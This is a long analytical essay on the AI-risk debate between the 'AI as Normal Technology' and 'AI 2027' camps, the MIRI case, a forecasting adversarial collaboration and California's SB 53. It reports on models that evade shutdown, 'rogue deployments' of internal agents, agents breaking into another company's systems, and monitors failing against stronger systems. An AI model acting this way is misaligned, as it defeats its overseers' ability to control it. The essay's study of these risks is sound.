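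*AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI is developed and adopted most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. The AI Futures Project's rebuttal, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, presents the essay's evidence at length. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as assessing criminal or insurance risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. They also compare AlphaZero, which taught itself in a few hours to play chess better than any human, with self-driving cars, which improved through a similar loop of practice and feedback but took more than two decades because nobody could safely let millions of unproven cars learn from their crashes. They expect societies to limit experiments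 on people too, which new knowledge in medicine or economics often requires.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that even an AI that improved its own design would not escape these limits, because the limits lie outside the system. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they say this is why their essay barely discusses recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if it happens. They also doubt that AI can do much better than trained humans with good tools. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform such people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests.

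AI as Normal Technology also argues that people can control AI without aligning it, by limiting what a system can do whatever its goals are, and that this does not look particularly hard. It notes that a reader can accept its economic argument and reject its safety argument.

Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, acknowledged in May 2026 that an attacker does not have to reorganize a company before doing damage, so misuse does not have to wait for slow adoption. They say the danger from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared. The common summary of their view, that the danger will come slowly because adoption is slow, is therefore wrong for hackers and terrorists.

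### Where the two arguments part

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the superintelligence view into three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the best humans, and those systems will transform the world very soon after. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the first claim, but their case does not depend on rejecting it. The main disagreement is over the second claim, specifically whether work done inside a data center is enough to produce a system with overwhelming abilities.

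*AI 2027*'s rebuttal to *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI companies are skilled users of AI and face little regulation, so slow adoption in hospitals does not affect how fast the companies' own research goes. Once they had superintelligence, they could use it on the remaining bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a system would have to learn from the real world, at the real world's pace. Neither side expects a sudden jump, but the rebuttal argues that continuous growth can still be dangerously steep.

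The exchange about self-driving cars shows how easily the two sides end up arguing about different questions. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the slow progress of self-driving cars reflects how inefficiently current AI learns from data, which could improve. This is a good answer to a claim about learning but a weaker one to a claim about permission, because a city that licenses a teenager after twenty hours of practice will not necessarily let a system with equally little experience drive a million cars. But AI research needs few such permissions, and the *AI 2027* argument depends on AI research moving fast.

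Several publications examine whether the feedback loop would take off inside a company. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that better software could yield dramatically more advanced systems within months, even with a fixed stock of chips. It considers two obstacles, the computing power needed for experiments and the months needed to train each new model, and finds plausible ways around both. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a third obstacle: a huge number of AI researchers helps only if someone can divide the work among them. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* adds a fourth, the supply of training data, on which AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year.

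The second disagreement is over control. In *AI 2027*, the monitors fail because they are weaker than the system they monitor, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect safeguards outside the system to work.

The two sides even describe the present differently. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors reported using AI for something like a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys probably asked different groups of doctors different questions, and neither figure shows how often the AI's answer changed a patient's treatment.

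### Other positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) regard human extinction as the default outcome. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than design them, so a system ends up with whatever goals happened to accompany success in training. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for reproducing, yet humans invented contraception. They think very few possible goals would be best served by leaving humanity and its resources alone, and that a system much smarter than humanity would achieve its goals. In their view, nobody would survive the first serious failure to learn from it. The argument requires only that somebody build such a system with anything like current methods, so it does not depend on a date or on AI automating its own research.

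Critics reply that developers have far more control than evolution did, since they can choose the training data, test for bad behavior and retrain. They add that current models mostly behave well. How much this matters was a crux in a debate between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that good behavior from a system people can switch off is weak evidence of how a system they cannot switch off would behave. That is reasonable, but it means almost no evidence available in advance could count against them. Following from this argument, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to restrict the scale of AI training and halt dangerous research.

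Yann LeCun, who estimates the risk as close to zero, rejects the first step of *AI 2027*. He expects human-level AI eventually but thinks language models cannot lead to it, because text contains too little of what an animal or small child learns about the physical world by looking at it. He has also argued in talks that errors accumulate when a model writes one word or word fragment at a time. If each step has an independent probability *e* of going wrong, an answer of *n* steps stays right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 37% for 1,000 steps and about 0.005% for 10,000.

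The weak point is the assumption of independence, because a model that detects its mistakes can correct them. Models now produce long mathematical proofs that survive checking, which would be almost impossible if the formula were right. LeCun's point about physical understanding is stronger, but an AI may be able to improve a training algorithm without understanding how a cup falls.

Other critics think the whole discussion distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors argued this in 2023, in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They said that identifiable companies are harming identifiable people by exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. In their view, speculation about powerful future minds makes the products sound impressive and shifts responsibility from the companies to the software.

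The view that AI's present harms should take priority over catastrophic risks is hard to refute, but the claim that discussing catastrophic risks distracts from present harms is testable. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, in which reading about catastrophic risks did not make participants less concerned about present ones. The experiments measured only individual concern, though, and catastrophic risks could still take up limited legislative time. People who prioritize present harms can also agree with Narayanan and Kapoor. A review of their essay, published on Jotwell, where law professors recommend recent scholarship, notes that their argument does not extend to laws against current harms such as deepfakes.

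Finally, some people think delay is the bigger danger. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Around 60 million people die each year, so if AI would greatly speed up medicine, even a short delay would mean many preventable deaths. But 60 million is 0.75% of the world's roughly 8 billion people. Even if AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. The main question is therefore whether delay would make AI safer or would only let somebody less careful take the lead.

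Kapoor and Narayanan make a more moderate case against delay. They argue that restricting model releases also cuts off legitimate users and does not contain capabilities for long, because rivals can match the leading models within months. In July 2026, by contrast, the *AI 2027* group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### The joint article of November 2025

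In July 2025 Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended a workshop with Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, where they looked for strong disagreements about the next few years but found none. Carlini then brought the two sets of authors together and drafted a joint article, which Asterisk published that November.

Both sides accept that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. They also accept that the world would not be normal if such systems arrived and spread within a decade. Both agree that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not have autonomous control of things like nuclear weapons or government decisions.

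Both camps went further on transparency than Anthropic had in July. Besides the required openness and whistleblower protections described earlier, they wanted independent audits during and after training, legal protection for outside safety researchers, and detailed reports from developers on why they believe their systems are safe. They agreed that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, so information on capability trends, incidents and test results should reach the public quickly. A company that followed these recommendations could not keep a system like Agent-4 secret for long. But their shared support does not show that disclosure would bring their views closer together. Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions to be able to adapt to surprises in general, while *AI 2027* is concerned with getting warning of a particular one.

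They also forecast that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI systems would not be able to "independently discover new science". Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, only barely agreed, since their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively.

The forecast about science was wrong on any ordinary reading, and it failed about a year after it was made, more than two years before its target date. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The result is an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. Specialists had failed to prove it since the late 1970s, so it is a weak objection that mathematics is not quite science or that people chose the problem.

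Both sides signed the forecast, so its failure doesn't clearly favor either. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that mathematics has hardly any of the external limits they describe, because a computer can check a proof without anything like a clinical trial. But they made no exception for mathematics in the forecast. AI research is also closer to mathematics than to medicine in this respect, since its experiments need chips rather than volunteers or regulatory approval. The proofs therefore make the early steps of *AI 2027* more believable, but they don't show what happens once AI has to work in the outside world.

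### What each side has said since

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has grown more confident. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A few months later, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated actual progress at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

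AI 2027 was wrong mostly about society. China had not merged its AI companies' research, and the public had not come to see AI as a leading problem nearly as fast as the scenario predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor had already noticed the same pattern in a 2021 forecast by Kokotajlo, which was very accurate about the technology and much less so about its social effects. This somewhat supports their view that technical progress is easier to predict than what people do with it.

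In the November 2026 debate, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil still gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. They agreed that a serious plan was needed at either probability.

In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defended the normal-technology framework, but only as applying until some discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. He said people should take that possibility seriously, although no milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. The emphasis has shifted since 2025, when he and Kapoor said that self-improvement was not a crux for them. If it has become one, the two sides now share a question on which AI companies hold much of the evidence. The keynote predates the November proofs.

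### What developers' documents could show

Developers could say a lot about how fast AI is automating AI research. The mid-2026 update shows how much depends on this. Its simplest model takes the factor by which AI speeds up coding, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate until the factor reaches 20, which is Kokotajlo's guess for full automation. With his doubling time of five months, the answer depends heavily on the starting point:

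| Current speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Months to full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | Top of the range in a METR study, which METR thinks is too low | 33 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's median estimate | 21 |
| 4 times | Average in Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026 | 13 |

Twenty months of disagreement come from a number that companies could measure much better than by asking their employees how productive they feel.

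The information developers publish now is less useful than it looks. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. OpenAI said, in a passage quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), that its coding system was accelerating its research and that many of its staff described their jobs as fundamentally different from two months before. But the amount of code shipped doesn't measure how fast research progresses. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the equivalent of 1.5 million top programmers speeds up algorithmic research only fourfold. It would be more useful for developers to report how much sooner they reach a given research result with AI.

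In May 2026, Google announced that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues credited Google for stating the cost. But the prompt ran to thousands of lines, and Google did not define what counted as human help or publish the prompt, the code or the logs. Without that information, outsiders could not tell how much the agents had done themselves.

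Documents could also report misbehavior. A system card describing a model that sabotaged safety research would be hard for anyone to dismiss, but one that reported no misbehavior would reassure few people, because both sides agree that tests often miss misalignment. Even bad findings can be ambiguous, as in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain's researchers and managers draw opposite conclusions from the same warning signs.

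These documents can provide little evidence about how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals, law firms and regulators know why they have or have not changed how they work. Developers do have usage data, but a system card reports tests of a model rather than how customers use it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite one usage figure, that fewer than 1% of users tried ChatGPT's "thinking" models on a given day almost a year after they were introduced.

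Theories about the long run are harder to settle, because no current test can show whether a system far smarter than people would share their goals, or whether some future architecture will succeed where language models fail. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should sway people for or against their view, because their argument concerns what happens after a capability exists. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that AI safety discussions should revolve around self-improvement. He has a point about misuse at least, since a model that helps someone make a weapon is dangerous whether or not it can build its own successor.

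## An experiment in settling the disagreement with evidence

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find evidence that would bring skeptics and worried experts closer together. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk of existential catastrophe from AI, had them argue for two months, and asked them to look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds about that risk. Their estimates of the risk barely changed, and the researchers calculated that answering even the best shared crux would remove only about a twentieth of the disagreement.

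That gives reason to doubt that disclosure will end the dispute. It is a weaker argument against disclosure as a policy, because a government can change what it does while people still disagree about the probability of catastrophe.

### Two months of organized argument

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes one that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran in April and May 2023. The same team published a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

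The skeptical group had nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The concerned group had 11 members, a mix of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Some of them were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarize each other's views.

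The concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The two groups' final estimates still did not overlap, since the highest among the skeptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the policy response to AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments were starting to pay attention.

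### Four explanations

The researchers considered four possible causes of the disagreement: poor understanding of the other side, different expectations for the years to 2030, different expectations for the long run, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

The two groups showed little sign of misunderstanding each other. In a final survey, each group listed the other side's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written for itself. Field's survey linked skepticism to unfamiliarity with safety concepts. This experiment is a stronger test of that link, because these skeptics spent two working weeks on the subject and stayed skeptical. People can summarize an argument without fully feeling its force, though, and three of the 11 concerned participants said they were dissatisfied with the skeptics.

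Other attempts at persuasion have had similar results. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments. Neither group changed the other's views much. Disagreements about AI are not unusually hard to resolve. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% of the answers amounted to yes, 24% to no, and 41% to "it's complicated".

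Differing expectations for the years to 2030 explained little of the gap either. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on several dozen. No single question accounted for more than roughly 5 to 10% of the disagreement.

Long-run expectations explained more. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (the medians were 90% for skeptics and 88% for the concerned). They disagreed about what would follow, and how soon. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic 2450. The same difference shows up in when they expected severe harm, a category that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being:

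| Period | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

The skeptics thought some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and killing everyone would be very hard. They also saw no good reason why an AI's goals should require killing everyone. The concerned group thought a wide range of goals would give an AI reason to take resources from humans or remove them as a threat.

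The disagreement rested on differences that have little to do with AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within decades. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something smarter, given that many large mammals died out when humans arrived. The groups also differed on whether a long series of things would have to go wrong for humanity to perish or go right for it to survive.

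The groups also trusted different people. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030, the concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6%, while the skeptics' median would not change.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which mapped the arguments about AI made on Lex Fridman's podcast, also concluded that the dispute is less about morals than about forecasts, causes, and what intelligence and control are. But developers can't publish many of the disputed facts, because they concern events decades away.

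The experiment may understate how much evidence can change people's minds, because the researchers chose these 22 people for how strongly they disagreed. An undecided legislator may be much easier to persuade than a superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% or a safety researcher who puts it at 25%.

### What an answer is worth

The researchers compared cruxes by their value of information, which is how much learning the answer is expected to change a belief. A crux can score low even when one possible answer would change the belief a lot, if that answer is very unlikely.

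The report gives two invented examples, which roughly match how informative the median participant's own best question was:

| | Concerned participant | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of existential catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the crux comes true | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate if it does | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |

For the concerned participant, the crux would be good news, such as a breakthrough in alignment. There is a 20% chance of moving down by 18.8 points and an 80% chance of moving up by 4.7 points. The expected shift is therefore

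0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 ≈ 7.5 percentage points.

For the skeptic the crux would be bad news, and the same calculation gives

0.2 × 2.37 + 0.8 × 0.59 ≈ 0.95 percentage points.

The possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the present one (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%), because anyone who expects to become more worried on balance should be more worried already. So a skeptic whose estimate is 0.1% would be inconsistent to expect more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1% or higher.

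The researchers measured the value of information with a logarithmic score rather than the simpler expected shift in percentage points. The logarithmic score gives more weight to changes among very small probabilities. They then divided the result by the most that any question could be worth to the participant, which is the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The concerned participant's question achieves about 5% of this maximum and the skeptic's nearly 10%, so the skeptic's question is better by this measure, although it moves the estimate by less than a percentage point.

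These percentages sound more discouraging than they should, because a figure like "only 5% as good as an oracle" partly reflects the choice of scale. If the simple measure is divided by its own maximum in the same way, the two questions score about 20% and 48%.

The researchers' second measure, the value of discrimination, compares two people. It is positive if the answer to a question is expected to bring their beliefs closer together and negative if it is expected to drive them apart. A question can be very informative to one person and still score negatively, as the one about alignment researchers changing their minds did. It would probably resolve "no", which would make the concerned more worried and leave the skeptics' views unchanged.

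### The best shared crux

The strongest crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The researchers paired every skeptic with every concerned participant. Some version of this question was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, and no other question was best for more than seven.

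The report works through the median pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators say yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave a yes a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into about 22%. They calculated that the gap would narrow to 21.48 points on average, a reduction of about 1.2 points or 5.35%. (Weighting the gaps in the table directly gives 21.7, a reduction of about one point. The published figure seems to come from applying a percentage calculated on the logarithmic scale to the gap in points. The conclusion is the same either way.)

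A yes from the evaluators would drive Blake and Yael further apart. They converge on average only because the evaluators will probably not say yes, and Yael would be reassured if years of testing found nothing. The median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% after a yes, which would still leave most of the gap between the groups. Some of the concerned participants thought a yes would mean that dangerous AI was closer, while others would be reassured that someone had run the test and caught the problem in time.

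There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the 5% figure. It describes only one question, whereas developers would publish many results over several years, and the researchers did not ask how participants would respond to several surprises together. It also depends on people predicting their own reactions, which they did badly. Concerned participants expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but within weeks policy news had made some of them less worried. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if AI caused two increasingly deadly disasters by 2030 was 37% when they were asked to think about it for ten minutes, but 17% after about an hour's thought on nearly the same question.

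Better questions may also exist. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to find them by having experts map out how near-term events would bear on the long-term risk.

### What has happened since

Evaluators have not yet answered METR's question with a clear yes, but they are closer to one than the median skeptic's 1% estimate suggested. *RepliBench* (2025), a set of 86 tasks, tests the separate skills a model would need to copy itself. The five models tested could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled with customer identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, later reported that several of these skills were improving, though only in simplified, controlled settings. AISI explained that a model that fails some of the tasks probably cannot replicate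 on its own, but that passing all of them would not show that a model can combine the skills.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they used internally. METR had access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how staff used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running autonomously without people knowing.

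The crux requires keeping such a deployment going once people try to shut it down, which is harder than starting it. "Evade being deactivated" is also vague, since it could mean renting spare servers under a false name or breaking into a well-guarded data center. OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, as METR reported the next month, but that does not show they could have survived a determined attempt to stop them. The question stays open until the end of 2030. The limited evidence so far came largely from an outside evaluator with private access, and the companies' published documents alone would not have supplied it.

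Most of the other forecasts also run to 2030, so it is too early to say which group was more accurate. Participants in the earlier tournament underestimated the pace of AI progress on at least one question. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

The two groups in the 2023 study also estimated the chance that, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an open Hilbert problem, or an open Millennium Prize problem. The concerned group's median was 10% and the skeptics' was 20%, so a solution would favor the skeptics as forecasters by only a factor of two. On METR's question, the concerned group gave 25% and the skeptics 1%, so a yes would favor the concerned group by a factor of 25, while a no would favor the skeptics by a factor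 of only about 1.3.

The participants expected their fears to hardly change if AI solved one of these problems. The median skeptic expected to put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved one and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned group's medians were 20% and about 24%, so a solution would, if anything, make that group slightly less worried. The participants might answer differently now, but their answers suggest that very impressive evidence about AI can leave this disagreement almost unchanged.

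### Changing a decision without changing a belief

Even an ideal test result would leave the two sides far apart, but disclosure could still help if policy doesn't have to wait for them to agree on a probability. One skeptic in the study thought the response to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should be the same as to a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

The skeptic was right about cheap policies but probably wrong about expensive ones. Suppose a policy costs *C* and removes a fraction *r* of the risk of a disaster that would do harm *L*. If the chance of the disaster is *p*, the policy is worth having when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*, which means *p* must be above *C* / (*r* × *L*). If that threshold is 0.1%, someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1% and someone who puts it at 25% should both support the policy. If the threshold is 5%, only the second person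 should. Both should probably support publishing test results, but they may well disagree about halting the training of new models.

Evidence matters to a decision when it moves somebody across the threshold, however far apart it leaves them. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose a security rule would cost $1 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of an AI-caused disaster costing $100 billion. It is worth having if that chance is above 2%. A worried official puts the chance at 20% and supports the rule. A skeptical official puts it at 0.5% and opposes it. A developer then publishes one of two test results:

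| | Worried official | Skeptical official | Gap in points | Do both support the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% | 0.5% | 19.5 | No |
| The model evades shutdown | 30% | 3% | 27 | Yes |
| The model fails to evade shutdown | 19% | 0.45% | 18.55 | No |

If the model evades shutdown, the officials disagree more than before, but both now want the rule. This result might look useless or worse on the researchers' measure of convergence. If the model fails, as both officials mostly expected, their beliefs and votes hardly change.

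The experiment also measured beliefs about one extreme outcome, while most proposed laws deal with much smaller harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the study's published data, includes a skeptic called Eve who put the chance of existential catastrophe at 3%. One crux was whether, before 2030, AI would be involved in at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks and a security breach would kill or injure at least 100 people. Eve thought this 15% likely and would have stayed at 3% if it happened, so the question had no value of information for her, though a legislature might reasonably pass a law in response to such events.

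Evidence can also narrow the range of plausible probabilities, a benefit that a single estimate can hide. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, compares AI risk to a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six, and a decision-maker who cares about stars should know both numbers. Looking at one of the uncertain sides narrows the range even if the best guess stays about the same. A test result could likewise narrow the range of AI risk for an official who mainly wants to rule out the worst case.

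Some disagreements would remain whatever a test showed. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* distinguishes people who think the risk is negligible from people who accept that it isn't but think society should ignore it anyway. A test can give the first group a reason to reconsider. The second group disagrees about where the threshold should be. The two officials might also disagree about that if one of them thought the rule would cost $20 billion a year. It is easier to debate the threshold before a test than afterward, when each side knows which threshold would favor its position. Anthropic's 2025 proposal left that debate for later.

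## California's SB 53, a law meant to produce evidence

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, follow those plans and report serious incidents to the state. In the first eleven months, outsiders have learned more from the law about whether companies keep their promises than about how dangerous their models are. Much of the evidence about danger goes to state officials in confidence, and companies may keep some of it to themselves.

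### From the veto to the law

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for shutting models down, and would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm, according to Lawfare. Newsom shared the goal of preventing catastrophes, but he thought the bill would restrict every use of frontier AI and did not suit the pace of the technology. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes his call for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". In effect, he wanted better evidence about where AI was heading before he accepted binding restrictions.

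The academics he consulted concluded in June 2025 that evidence of weapons and loss-of-control risks had grown since the veto. Much of what they cited came from developers' own documents. Anthropic had written in February that its next model might well need stronger safeguards against weapons misuse, and in May it added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need. Google had reported in its model card (Google's name for a system card) for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. So Bommasani and colleagues were already using voluntary disclosures the way advocates of disclosure hope policymakers will.

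They wanted developers to be open about their safety practices, their testing, how they acquire training data, and what effects their models have after release. They also recommended a "safe harbor", or legal protection, for outside researchers who test models. They advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

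Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, expanded SB 53 to follow the report, according to his July 9, 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The final law is narrower than the report's recommendations. It does not cover training data or create a safe harbor, and a committee analysis for the California Assembly called it "a very light-touch approach". Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions, but under the final law the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

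### Why voluntary publication was not enough

According to the law's opening findings, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but not every developer's reporting was "consistent and sufficient".

Some disclosures were late or missing. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later, so people were using the model before they could read about its risks. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from OpenAI's framework that promises to release test results for "major deployments", which leaves OpenAI to decide what counts as major.

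xAI's record was worse. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts that the company's draft framework of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, and that a fuller version arrived six months after its own deadline. The new version barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. It explained that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

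*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The large frontier developers scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

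The fall from 58 to 40 probably overstates how much companies changed, because the researchers also changed the indicators and added companies. The 2024 score had risen partly because companies sent in reports containing new information, whereas in 2025 the team had to collect the information itself for six of the 13 companies. Many of the indicators, such as energy use and data workers' pay, have little to do with catastrophe, but the findings on risk tests are more relevant. Companies usually published their test results, but often without enough detail about their methods for outsiders to reproduce them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model that has already seen the questions will look more capable than it is.

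### Who has to comply

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which AGORA's copy of the law defines as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later training, such as fine-tuning, counts toward the total. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 20,000 of them would need about five months to reach the threshold.

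Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could therefore train a very powerful model and only have to publish basic facts about it, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law's fines also apply only to large developers, so this laboratory could fail to report an incident without risking a fine under the law.

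Outsiders cannot easily check whether a model is over the computing threshold, because training compute is among the things companies disclose least. The Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by January 1, 2027, and the legislature told it to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify.

### What the law requires, and who can check it

| Duty | Evidence it yields | Who can check it |
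|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | The tests, thresholds and safeguards that the company promises | The public can compare the framework with later system cards, but cannot see most of what staff do |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | The public can see what is missing and repeat some tests on the released model |
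| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | The company's own assessment of models it may not have released | The state reads the summaries but has no power under SB 53 to test the models |
| Report critical safety incidents | The date, a short description and why the event qualifies | The state can review a report, while the public gets only anonymous totals |
| Protect whistleblowers | Warnings of serious danger or of violations | The attorney general can investigate, while the public gets only anonymous totals |
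| Explain redactions | The kind of information removed, and the reason | Neither, unless someone obtains the original |

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. But SB 53 sets no minimum standards for most of them. For example, a company must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but it does not have to use any. Because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, a company that promises more takes on more legal risk, which gives companies a reason to write vaguely.

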